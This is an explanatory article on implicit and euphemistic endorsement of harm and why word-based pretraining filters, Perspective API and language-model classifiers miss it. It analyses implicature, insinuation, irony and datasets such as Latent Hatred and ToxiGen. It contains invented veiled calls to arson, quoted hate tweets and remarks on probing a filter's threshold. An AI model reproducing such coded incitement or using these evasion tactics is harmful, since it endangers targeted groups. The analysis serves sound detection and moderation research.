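# Implicit, coded and euphemistic endorsement of harm that word-based filters miss

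## How filters score text for harm, and what they are meant to catch

Implicit endorsement of harm is text that approves of, justifies or encourages harm without saying so outright or using any word that would trip an automatic filter. The writer may hint, use a code word or euphemism, alter a spelling, joke, or argue in the tone of a policy paper. Online platforms encounter such writing in their moderation queues, as do language model developers when they choose training text.

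A language model is first trained to predict the text of a pretraining corpus, a very large collection that comes mostly from the web. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open English corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than four billion documents. Roughly four fifths of the tokens come from web pages. That is too much text for people to read, so developers use programs to choose which pages to keep.

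Developers filter harmful text out of training data for two reasons. The first is to shape the model's behaviour, since a model trained on abusive text is more likely to produce it. The second is to limit what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, describes filtering out text related to biological threats so that the model never learns the science. This kind of filter can select by topic, because a page on the subject is unwanted whatever its writer thinks. But a page's topic doesn't show whether it endorses harm, so a filter that deleted every page about massacres would also delete histories of them.

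Common practice is cruder than either aim suggests. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that filter out particular web addresses or explicit profanity, and these remove only a small amount of harmful content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a developer's account, lists filters for personal data and "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future training runs.

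### Depicting, discussing and endorsing

Take one subject, an arson attack on a hostel for asylum seekers, and four invented passages about it. A news report depicts the harm:

> Two men poured petrol through the door of the Mill Road hostel shortly after midnight. The fire killed three residents.

A criminologist discusses it:

> Attacks on hostels tend to come in clusters. People who burn one have often just watched another burn on the news, and few admit afterwards that they meant to kill anyone.

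A commenter endorses it openly:

> Good. Burn the other four as well, and kill anyone who gets in the way.

And a neighbour endorses it in clean vocabulary:

> It has been so peaceful on Mill Road since the hostel went. The children play outside again. There are four more buildings like it in the county, and matches cost next to nothing.

None of the neighbour's sentences approves of arson, but a reader who knows about the fire infers a suggestion from the mentions of the peace, the four buildings and the matches. If challenged, the neighbour can say the post was about noise. This ability to disown an implied meaning by pointing to the literal one is called plausible deniability.

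*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates web pages that discuss harm from those that promote it. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with harm. "Topical" pages report on it, study it or help people through it, as a suicide-prevention article does. "Toxic" pages promote it. The news report and the criminologist's passage are Topical, and the commenter's is Toxic. Judged by intent, the neighbour's should also be Toxic, but the scheme also describes that class as "explicitly harmful content", so it is unclear where implied endorsement belongs.

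### Blocklists and word statistics

Suppose the neighbour's lines come at the end of a village forum post, after about 600 characters on bin collections and parking. A developer's pipeline has to keep or drop the page.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes any document containing a listed word. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, filtered it this way using a public list of "bad words", according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). That list consists mainly of sexual and hateful terms. A more relevant list, with "kill", "killed" and "burn" on it, would remove the commenter's call for arson, but also the news report and the criminologist's text. It would keep the forum page, which contains none of the listed words. Adding "matches" would catch that page but also remove many camping guides. *Toxicity of the Commons* describes a similar risk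 of flagging harmless text in an archive of historical newspapers, where "bitch", a common entry on such lists, always referred to a female dog or other animal.

A word-statistics classifier replaces the fixed list with learned weights. Soldaini and colleagues used fastText, a small program fast enough for billions of pages. In its basic form fastText gives every word a vector (a list of numbers), averages the vectors of a sentence, and computes

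p = σ(w · v̄ + b)

where v̄ is the average, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Since v̄ is only an average, each word pushes the score up or down by a fixed amount whatever its neighbours are. Developers can add short runs of words as extra features, which recovers a little of the word order. Blocklists and classifiers of this type are both lexical scorers: their verdict depends mainly on which words occur.

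The labelled examples came from the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, a set of forum comments tagged as toxic, severely toxic, threatening, insulting, obscene or hateful towards an identity. For their "hate" detector, Soldaini and colleagues counted every tagged comment as a positive unless "obscene" was its only tag. A second detector, for NSFW content, used the obscene comments as positives. "Hate" in this filter therefore includes many ordinary insults, and the classifier learned the vocabulary people use when they are nasty to each other in comment threads.

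The team then ran both detectors over web pages sentence by sentence and deleted any sentence that scored above 0.4. This would miss the neighbour's suggestion, which exists only across sentences that the classifier never receives together. "The children play outside again" is harmless by itself, and so is the price of matches. Lowering the cut-off would probably not help much. On Reddit comments, the scores bunched near 0 and near 1, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 flagged much the same text. A far stricter threshold of 0.0004 generally gave better models, but it removed so much text that the corpus would have missed its target size.

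### Perspective API as an instrument

Perspective API is a neural toxicity scorer that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. A neural network can take a word's context into account, so in principle it can distinguish killing a computer process from killing a neighbour. Perspective API was the field's standard tool for years. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

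The tool measures toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make people leave ...". The forum post is not rude, and neighbours who share its view would stay and perhaps add comments of their own. Even a scorer that measured toxicity perfectly would therefore let the post through, and more training data would not change that under the same definition.

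Hartmann and colleagues raise two other problems with the definition. They cite evidence that toxic posts often hold readers' attention. In one experiment, removing such posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. They also found that Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and the likelihood of driving people away, while the instructions to annotators accepted either one, so the model was trained on labels that don't quite match the description given to its users.

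Jigsaw's filter gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a text is "80 per cent toxic", and the score does not measure how severe the text is, how common such texts are or how many people would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half not, a mix no real corpus resembles. Each research team picks its own cut-off, often without reporting it.

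Hartmann and colleagues report that the system also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit the published documentation did not mention. On the forum page, those characters are all about bins and parking. Users can work around the limit as Mendu and colleagues did, by cutting pages into 500-character pieces and keeping the highest score. But the system still scores each piece without the thread, the speaker or the news of the fire, which the neighbour's hint depends on.

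Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. Retraining was reasonable because slurs and coded language keep changing, but the way it was done harmed research. When one group rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by a net 49 per cent, although the texts had not changed. The same rescoring changed the order of the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking.

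Nobody will be able to repeat such a check once Perspective closes. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets to preserve some record. The tool's errors will persist after it closes because researchers, including some at Google and DeepMind, used it to filter pretraining text, and researchers then used it to grade language models. A type of harm that Perspective misses during filtering tends to go unnoticed during grading too.

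### A language model with a written policy

The newest approach is to give a language model a written policy along with the text and ask whether the text violates the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models built to do this with any policy a developer supplies. Developers can therefore change what the filter looks for by editing the policy, whereas a fastText classifier would need new labels and retraining.

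This is the first real chance of detecting the forum page. The model can process the whole post at once, and it has general knowledge that matches can set a hostel on fire. It still lacks the rest of the thread and any local news it did not learn in training. Detection also requires that the policy include the right question.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) print their full scoring prompt. They ask the model to consider content, context and tone and to score the text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Text that encourages violence gets a 4, and threats or calls to action get a 5. But "depictions of moderate violence" and brief mentions of crime get a 3, so the score depends on both a text's subject and its stance. The news report about Mill Road could get a 3 just for the events it describes. The forum page gets at least a 4 if the model recognizes the hint,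 and quite possibly a 0 if it doesn't.

Arnett and colleagues use a four-step scale: objective mention (0), implied bias or implicit suggestions of violence (1), clearly stated bias (2) and overt promotion (3). They told annotators to disregard slurs and offensive terms so that single words would not decide the score. Implicit endorsement has its own level, but it is the lowest one above harmless, and their pipeline keeps mildly toxic texts with a content warning while rewriting the worst. The scale treats more explicit text as more severe, so a veiled suggestion to burn down four occupied buildings would rank below an openly stated prejudice.

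Models can misapply a policy even when they have the full context, and small models make odd mistakes. One that Maini and colleagues tried gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, for self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the writer had joked about the earth ending in a "merciful ball of fire". Another gave kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for "illegal activity".

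TechInformed, a trade publication, reports OpenAI's own caveats that its safeguard models can take too much computing time for constant use, and that classifiers with large labelled training sets can still do better on some complex risks. For trillions of tokens, the usual solution is to have a strong model label a sample and then train a smaller model on the labels. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages and trained a small classifier on the results. They ran that classifier and a mid-sized language model on the full corpus and kept the higher of the two scores. This method is particularly weak on implicit text, because when the strong model misses a hint, the smaller one learns from that page as an example of safe writing.

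### Recall and precision

Two ratios describe how well a filter does. Recall is the share of truly harmful texts that it flags; the remainder are its misses, or false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful. Here are invented counts for 10,000 web pages:

| True nature of the page | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses harm openly | 58 | 12 | 70 |
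| Endorses harm implicitly | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Only depicts or discusses harm | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| Unrelated to harm | 0 | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| All pages | 75 | 9,925 | 10,000 |

The filter flags 60 of the 100 harmful pages, a recall of 0.60. It flags 75 pages in total, so its precision is 0.80, and it classifies more than 99 per cent of all pages correctly. Its recall is 0.83 (58 of 70) on the openly worded harmful pages but 0.07 (2 of 30) on the implicit ones. A respectable overall recall can therefore hide an almost complete failure on a minority of the harmful text, and published evaluations of corpus filters rarely report recall separately for open and implicit wording.

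Mendu and colleagues compared Perspective with GPT-4o, which they prompted with a written policy, on 491 web pages labelled by two experts. On Toxic pages, Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of them. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Its recall was lower on hate and violence (0.61) and on ideological harm such as disinformation (0.57), and pages that only report a hateful act or statement were a main source of confusion. With the same policy, recall was only 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 for Gemma 2 27B. The team had tuned the policy's wording on GPT-4o, so a policy needs to be tested with the model that will apply it. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may well do better.

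The way the test pages were chosen can also hide misses. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o search a million random pages for any that might touch on their harms, then drew most of the test set from the roughly 50,000 it picked. In an earlier trial, this first pass had found all of roughly 200 harmful or sensitive pages, but the team had collected those pages by searching for the topics by name. The first pass could drop a page like the neighbour's, which never names its topic, and that page would then not count as a miss when a filter's recall was measured.

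## Implied meaning, irony and rhetorical questions

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) is the usual starting point for explaining how readers understand the suggestion in a post like the neighbour's. Grice, a philosopher, separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. The hearer works out an implicature from the words and the situation together.

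In Grice's first example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other person replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The hearer gathers from the last remark that the friend is the sort of person who might steal, though the speaker never said so.

### From literal words to inferred approval

Grice's explanation rests on a Cooperative Principle, the expectation that people in a conversation will contribute what its purpose requires. Under its maxims, speakers should give enough information but not too much, avoid saying what they believe to be false or have no evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a speaker openly breaks one of these maxims but shows no sign of giving up on the conversation, the hearer looks for a belief that would make the remark sensible.

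The neighbour's last sentence was "There are four more buildings like it in the county, and matches cost next to nothing." A reader might get from there to approval as follows:

1. Literally, the county has four similar buildings and matches are cheap.
2. The price of matches has no obvious bearing on hostels or quiet streets, so the remark looks irrelevant.
3. The neighbour otherwise writes sensibly, so there is probably a point to it.
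4. The hostel burned down, matches start fires, and the neighbour has just listed the good things that followed.
5. The remark becomes relevant if the neighbour thinks that somebody could easily burn the other four, and that this would be welcome too.
6. The neighbour can expect readers to work this out and does nothing to stop them.

Step 4 requires knowledge of the news and the world that the sentence doesn't contain. A lexical scorer processes only the words in the sentence, so it can't do anything beyond step 1.

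An omission can carry an implicature as well. *Logic and Conversation* gives the famous example of a teacher's reference for a philosophy job that says only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know that the employer wants more than this, so the employer concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. Similarly, an account of the Mill Road fire that listed every scorched car but left out the three dead residents would convey that the deaths didn't matter, without using any word a filter could flag.

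### Approval that a sentence takes for granted

Suppose that another villager writes:

> The police are holding up the job that the Mill Road fire started.

On the surface this is a complaint about the police, but the speaker also takes for granted that there is a job and that the fire started it. Calling the burning of hostels a job suggests that someone ought to finish it. Information that a speaker marks as taken for granted is called a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many everyday constructions that trigger one, including verbs such as "stop" and "continue" and descriptions of the form "the so-and-so".

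The standard test for an assumption built into a sentence is whether it survives when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "The police aren't holding up the job that the fire started" and "Are the police holding up the job that the fire started?" both drop the complaint about the police but keep the assumption that the fire started a job. A reader who objects "that's not true" to the original complaint will seem to be defending the police. Readers who had never thought of the fire as the start of anything may adopt the assumption just to follow the sentence, which philosophers call accommodation.

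Presuppositions are harder to take back than implicatures. The neighbour could add "not that anyone should use them" after the line about matches, and the post would still make sense. But the villager can't add "but there is no job" to the original complaint without retracting it. Presuppositions should also be somewhat easier to detect, since the grammar marks where the assumption is, though a program would still have to identify what the "job" was.

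### Insinuation and what a hint buys

In Grice's account, the hearer assumes that the speaker is trying to help. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* examines speakers who are only half cooperative. A speaker who insinuates says something literally harmless to convey a risky message, and wants the audience to understand that message without the speaker having to acknowledge it. Camp's oldest example is Henry II of England, who is said to have asked in 1170 whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. His knights killed the Archbishop of Canterbury, and the king denied that he had meant them to.

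Objecting to an insinuation is awkward because the objector has to put the message into words first. If someone on the forum asks "So you want people to burn down the other four?", the neighbour can answer "You said it, not me." A word-based filter would make this worse because only the objector's post contains "burn".

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, set out what the speaker gains with a model of a driver whom a police officer has stopped. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. He can keep quiet, offer a bribe openly, or hint that it might be best to "take care of it here". With invented figures of $50 for the bribe, $200 for the ticket and $5,000 for an arrest, the costs are:

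| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost if half are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offer openly | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hint | $50 | $200 | $125 |

If q is the share of honest officers and c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest, a hint costs q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ on average. That is less than either alternative whenever some officers are honest and some are not.

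The result depends on the assumption that a corrupt officer will act on a vaguer remark than an honest one. The honest officer may understand the hint but needs evidence that will stand up in court, and innocent drivers sometimes say the same things. If both kinds responded to directness in the same way and in proportion to it, hinting would never be the best choice. The driver would then do best to offer a bribe openly if the share of honest officers were below (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀), about 3 per cent with these figures, and to keep quiet otherwise.

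Similarly, on a forum, sympathisers will take up a faint suggestion, but a moderator has to be able to justify deleting a post. The neighbour does best by writing something clear enough for sympathisers to take up but too faint for the moderator to justify deleting. An automatic filter probably makes this easier, since a writer can find its threshold by posting and seeing what disappears.

The model doesn't explain hints that fool nobody, such as the gangster's remark that it would be a shame if something happened to your shop. Pinker and colleagues suggest that people treat explicit statements as certain and hints as slightly less than certain, so a denial only has to be possible. They add that hints depend on their setting in a way that plain statements don't. An eavesdropper can understand "I'll pay you $50" but may not understand "take care of it here". Speakers can therefore still deny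 their meaning to an imagined wider audience, even when the person addressed has no doubt about it. The theory makes testable predictions, but the paper reports no experiments on them. If the theory is right, people who sort web pages for a training corpus are in the eavesdropper's position and may miss hints that the intended readers understand.

### When the denial fails

Elizabeth Fricker argues that we can hold a speaker to a statement but never to an insinuation, because what was insinuated depends on the speaker's private intentions. Camp disagrees. She argues that a denial is plausible only if the words have another reasonable reading, given the conversation so far and some set of background assumptions that would make the remark at least minimally cooperative. If every reasonable reading has the same objectionable consequence, the speaker is responsible for it.

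The neighbour's claim that the post was about noise does poorly on this test because noise explains the peace and the children but not the matches. A better excuse would be that the post warned how easily someone could attack the other hostels. That explains the matches, although it would be odd for a warning to open by celebrating the last fire. A reader who had only the post might reluctantly accept this excuse. It would be very hard to accept if the same account had posted the four addresses the day before.

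Courts in the United States have reasoned similarly. In one case, anti-abortion activists distributed posters with the names and addresses of doctors, and a key explained that grey type meant wounded and a line through the name meant killed. The court treated the posters as threats because people had murdered several abortion providers in the previous three years and posters in that format had become known as death threats. A reader who did not know this history would not have recognized the threat.

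### Irony, joking and rhetorical questions

Irony gives speakers another way to disown what they say. In Grice's example, a man whose friend has just betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend." His listeners know about the betrayal and know that he can't believe what he is saying, so they look for a related proposition that he might believe, and the obvious one is the opposite. Someone who insinuates something can claim to have meant only the literal meaning, but someone who claims to have been ironic or joking can disown the literal meaning as well.

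This allows the same words to mock a view or to promote it. Consider another invented post:

> Wonderful news from Mill Road. Three fewer neighbours and house prices up ten per cent.

On a satirical website, the target of the post is people who would weigh three lives against the value of a semi-detached house. On a forum whose members campaigned against the hostel, the post is probably a celebration. Readers interpret it differently because of what they believe about the writer, and they lose that context when someone copies the two sentences elsewhere. Sometimes even the original post can't be clearly classed as satire or celebration. Camp discusses "kidding on the square", where a speaker makes a real joke and also means it, and notes that speakers may themselves be unsure how serious they were.

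Readers use cues to judge whether a statement is meant literally. When a draft protester said in the 1960s that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was the president, the Supreme Court found that this was political hyperbole, citing the conditional wording, the setting of a political rally and the audience's laughter. In a later defamation case, a court relied on an emoticon of a face with its tongue out. Tone of voice, pauses and facial expressions also help. Of these cues, only the wording and the emoticon are likely to survive in text taken from a web page.

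A joke can also be a deliberate part of the message. Camp describes a website on which animal rights activists published a list of "Top Twenty Terror Tactics" along with information about employees of an animal testing company. They added "Now don't go getting any funny ideas!" and a statement that they stayed within the law while supporting people who chose not to. A court still held the activists liable for threats. A filter that scores text with disclaimers as less harmful would rate this page as safer than the same page without them. This single case doesn't show how common the method is among extremist publications.

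Rhetorical questions also give deniability, because the speaker asserts nothing. A protester in Mississippi asked "Where's a pipe-bomber when you need him?" every time he saw a particular abortion provider, and a court upheld his conviction. The question presupposes that people sometimes need a pipe-bomber. Detroit bank robbers used no violent words in 1926 when they asked a cashier about his nice little family and whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything broke it up.

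### Intention, text or uptake

An author's intention helps show whether a text endorses harm, but it can be hard to establish. Judging by intention gives the right answer for satire of bigotry, which may consist entirely of bigoted sentences and still endorse nothing. It also protects sincere questions. "Are the other four hostels insured against fire?" is a sensible question from a councillor, but a menacing one when written under the neighbour's post. However, an anonymous web page has no author to consult, and authors who explain themselves aren't always reliable. Camp recounts how Donald Trump, who had invited Russia to find Hillary Clinton's missing emails, later said that he had been joking in front of 25,000 people and that the media had cut the laughter. Anyone could check that he had made the remark at a small press conference where nobody laughed, but this wouldn't establish what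 he had privately intended.

Labelling by the text alone avoids such guesswork and lets labellers reach the same answer, but it gives the worst results on this material. It would count the satirist's page as endorsement because of its wording and let the neighbour's pass. Presupposition is the main exception, because so much of it is in the grammar.

A third possibility is uptake, meaning how readers take a text. A local paper might run the headline "Crime falls on Mill Road after hostel fire". The reporter has two sets of police figures and does not mean to praise anyone, but people who want the other hostels gone share the story as proof that arson works. Someone studying how violence spreads would want to record that reaction, but it seems unfair to label the article by it. By that standard, any honest history of a massacre would become an endorsement once people who approved of the massacre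 enjoyed it. In practice, the reactions are also often on a different page from the article.

Camp's answer, which is close to the one courts use, is that what counts is how a reasonable audience would interpret the words in their context. Defining implicit endorsement by what a competent reader infers is much the same. Under that definition, the satirist and the councillor did not implicitly endorse harm, and the reporter probably didn't either, although a reporter who had seen how readers were using such headlines would have less of an excuse for publishing another.

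It is then hard to decide who the reasonable reader is. Some legal scholars have proposed a "reasonable abortion provider" standard for the poster cases, arguing that only people who remember the earlier murders can judge whether fear is reasonable. Others object that a standard fitted to each group's experience eventually turns into private opinion. Labellers of web text have the same problem. A reasonable labeller in another country who has never heard of Mill Road will mark the neighbour's post as harmless.

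For a page with no known author, this suggests giving labellers the site, date and surrounding thread where available, and letting them answer "can't tell" otherwise. It would also help to record the literal and inferred stances separately. Satire would then be marked as endorsing harm literally but not by inference, and the neighbour's post the reverse. With a single harmfulness score, disagreement over what the words mean looks the same as disagreement over how bad they are.

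### How well language models read between the lines

A filter built on a language model has to draw these inferences itself, and recent tests give mixed results. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) assembled 271 implicatures checked by trained linguists. They showed models an exchange and asked whether the implied belief was true or false. On routine cases, such as "some" implying "not all", the best models matched people. On invented two-line dialogues, the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning on, scored 0.81, against 0.91 for people. On implicatures from real telephone conversations, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.60, against 0.78 for people, and the other leading models in the comparison did worse than chance.

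The telephone set has only 50 items, so each one moves a score by two points. The human figure isn't quite comparable with the models' scores, because people rated likelihood on a seven-point scale while the models chose between true and false. The high scores on routine cases should also be read with caution, because two models got every "some" item right without seeing the utterance, which suggests they were relying on what is usually true.

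The same study tested how models and people respond when a speaker takes back an implicature. This matters for moderation because veiled posts often come with disclaimers, and later posts in a thread can make a hint clearer or cancel it. On the telephone conversations, the best model both recognised the implicature and lowered its confidence after the retraction in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for people. GPT-5.4's judgement stayed the same in 96 per cent of cases when the next remark was irrelevant, but it moved in the right direction in only 32 per cent of cases when the remark strengthened or cancelled the implied belief.

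Every item in that test contained a real implicature, so a model that always reported a hidden meaning would have scored perfectly on recognition. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) checks for this by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation around it. "Don't you feel cold?" might be a plain question, an offer to turn on the heating, or a timid guest's request that the host close the window. Models had to choose among five readings, each of which would be right in some setting. On 400 difficult items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.67, while people averaged 0.88. The gap is smaller on ordinary questions, since the researchers chose the difficult items partly because people had disagreed with the reading that GPT-4o wrote for them.

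Arai and Ren repeatedly found that models inferred hostility from one negative detail where people gave the speaker the benefit of the doubt. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A filter that made the same mistake would flag the councillor's question about insurance. A stricter instruction to look for hidden meanings could therefore raise recall on implicit text but lower precision.

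Small models did much better when prompts took them through the surface question, the context and the speaker's likely intent. GPT-5-nano rose from 41 to 73 per cent on the full set, while larger models barely changed. Such prompts are useful for corpus filtering, where cost favours small models. Model size still matters, however. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models with human readers and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o came closest to the human readers, while smaller models were weaker overall. Stronger models were available by late 2026, so these scores are a better guide to the kinds of mistake models make than to their current limits.

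None of these tests scores irony separately. Arai and Ren report that models in earlier studies tended to fall back on the literal reading when a figurative one was available. They suggest this is because written records of sarcasm rarely explain how anyone recognised it. Models will flag satire that they read literally and let through sincere endorsements of harm that they read as satire. Latent Hatred, a dataset of implicit hate speech, has a category for irony, so it allows a more direct test.

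## Datasets of implicit hate and what detectors score on them

Most evidence about how well detectors catch veiled hostility comes from a few datasets of short texts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) introduced one made up mainly of tweets from American hate groups and their followers. Many later studies train or test on it.

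### Latent Hatred

The team started with eight ideological clusters of hate groups, including neo-Nazis, the Ku Klux Klan, anti-immigrant groups and Black separatists. They collected 4,748,226 tweets, retweets and replies posted from 2015 to 2017 by the three most-followed accounts in each cluster.

They then cut the collection down in three steps. First they identified the 25 nouns, adjectives and hashtags most distinctive of each ideology and kept only tweets that contained at least one. Next they ran HateSonar, an older classifier that sorts text into hateful, offensive and neutral, and dropped everything it marked as offensive. Finally they deleted every tweet with a word from NoSwear or Hatebase, two public lists of swear words and slurs.

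Latent Hatred was therefore built from tweets that pass a word filter. That makes it a good source of implicit endorsement but limits its other uses. Its mix of explicit and implicit tweets doesn't show how common each kind is, because the team had already tried to remove the explicit ones. A blocklist is bound to fail on it, so that failure is weak evidence of how blocklists perform elsewhere. And a tweet written in code was included only if it also contained one of the 200 or so distinctive terms, so the best-disguised tweets may be missing.

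Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet. By majority vote, 933 were explicit hate, 4,909 implicit hate and 13,291 not hateful. All three workers agreed on 45.6 per cent of the tweets. Agreement fell below 30 per cent when crowd workers sorted the implicit tweets into finer categories, so the team trained three research assistants to do it instead. The assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 and later 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They removed 756 of the 4,909 tweets, about 15 per cent, because they judged them not hateful.

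Some categories were now very small, so the team added to three of them, using tweets selected by a classifier trained on the first batch and posts from two other datasets. The assistants labelled these too, which brought the total to 6,346. The table gives an example of each category and the share of it that the team's best detector misclassified as harmless.

| Category | Example | Before topping up | After | Missed |
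|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Inferiority | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
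| Stereotypes and misinformation | A request that someone tell black people in Chicago to stop killing one another | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

Incitement, the category closest to endorsing violence, had the most misses. It includes displays of unity and praise for hate groups and their heroes, and praise tends to contain pleasant words.

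The low figure for irony looks like good news, but I would not lean on it.

The three categories with the fewest misses are the three to which ElSherief and colleagues added examples chosen by a classifier, and they warn that such examples may be easier for classifiers. Of 100 misses they examined by hand, 15 involved irony. Accounts run by hate groups probably post little satire of bigotry, so the dataset can't show how often a detector would flag such satire by mistake.

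### What the first detectors scored

The usual summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. These are the 2021 results for telling implicit hate from harmless tweets:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Perspective API | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Word-count classifier trained on Latent Hatred | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
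| BERT trained on Latent Hatred | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| BERT with extra paraphrased training tweets | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The team had already removed every tweet that HateSonar marked as offensive, which put HateSonar at a disadvantage. Perspective caught more than half of the implicit hate, but half of what it flagged was harmless. Its accuracy was 64 per cent. Labelling every tweet harmless would have been about as accurate, because roughly two thirds of them are.

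The third row is surprising because a classifier that only counts words came within six points of BERT, a neural network that uses each word's context, on a dataset with the slurs removed. Lexical scorers can evidently detect some implicit hate if they are trained on it, but they are probably detecting the subject matter of these particular accounts. Even BERT tended to flag harmless tweets that contained "Jew" or "Black", and it associated any discussion of diversity with white grievance.

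A quarter of the misses depended on how the writer framed a person or group, as when someone describes a Nazi soldier as "super cool". In 19 per cent, the hostility lay in the link between two clauses, as in "I like him and he's white". Coded symbols such as #WPWW ("white pride world wide") accounted for 15 per cent. The team added entries from the knowledge databases Wikidata and ConceptNet to supply missing knowledge, but the scores didn't improve.

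### ToxiGen

People who hate a group write about it a lot, so a detector trained on their posts can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate. In one earlier dataset, more than 93 per cent of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were labelled toxic. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, tried to break this link by having the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements for each group. The team found no profanity or slurs in 98.2 per cent of the statements.

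The researchers showed GPT-3 five example sentences about a group, all toxic or all benign, and had it write a similar one. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier during generation to steer GPT-3 towards text that the classifier would get wrong. The program favoured text that scored as benign when the prompt was toxic, and text that scored as toxic when the prompt was benign.

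The team used AUC (area under the ROC curve) to measure how much training on ToxiGen helped. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two hateful posts score 0.7 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of one hateful and one harmless post, the hateful post scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

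HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive Reddit comments, rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred after training on ToxiGen. On DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool a classifier, it rose from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.66. These are real gains on human writing, but the detector still ranks about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. On ToxiGen's own test items, HateBERT rose from 0.57 to 0.96, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to GPT-3's statements.

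### How far to trust the labels

Most statements in ToxiGen have no human label. They count as toxic if the examples in their prompt were toxic, regardless of what GPT-3 wrote in response. In one check, annotators confirmed the toxic label for 67.7 per cent of statements generated without the classifier in the loop and 40.3 per cent of those generated with it. The lower figure is not very surprising, because a search for toxic text that the classifier scores as benign will often find harmless statements that it has scored correctly.

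That check used only 62 toxic prompts. A larger one, with 8,960 statements, reversed the order, with "toxic" labels correct for 57.9 per cent of ordinary statements and 66.9 per cent of adversarial ones. It is therefore unclear which method gives more accurate toxic labels, but in both checks at least three in ten were wrong. The benign labels were correct at least 90 per cent of the time. A detector trained on the prompt labels will learn to treat some harmless remarks about minorities as toxic, the error ToxiGen was meant to correct.

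The annotators also missed a clear case of implicit endorsement. They marked as harmless a message thanking MGTOW ("Men Going Their Own Way") for getting the writer through a hard time, probably because they did not know that MGTOW is a misogynistic movement.

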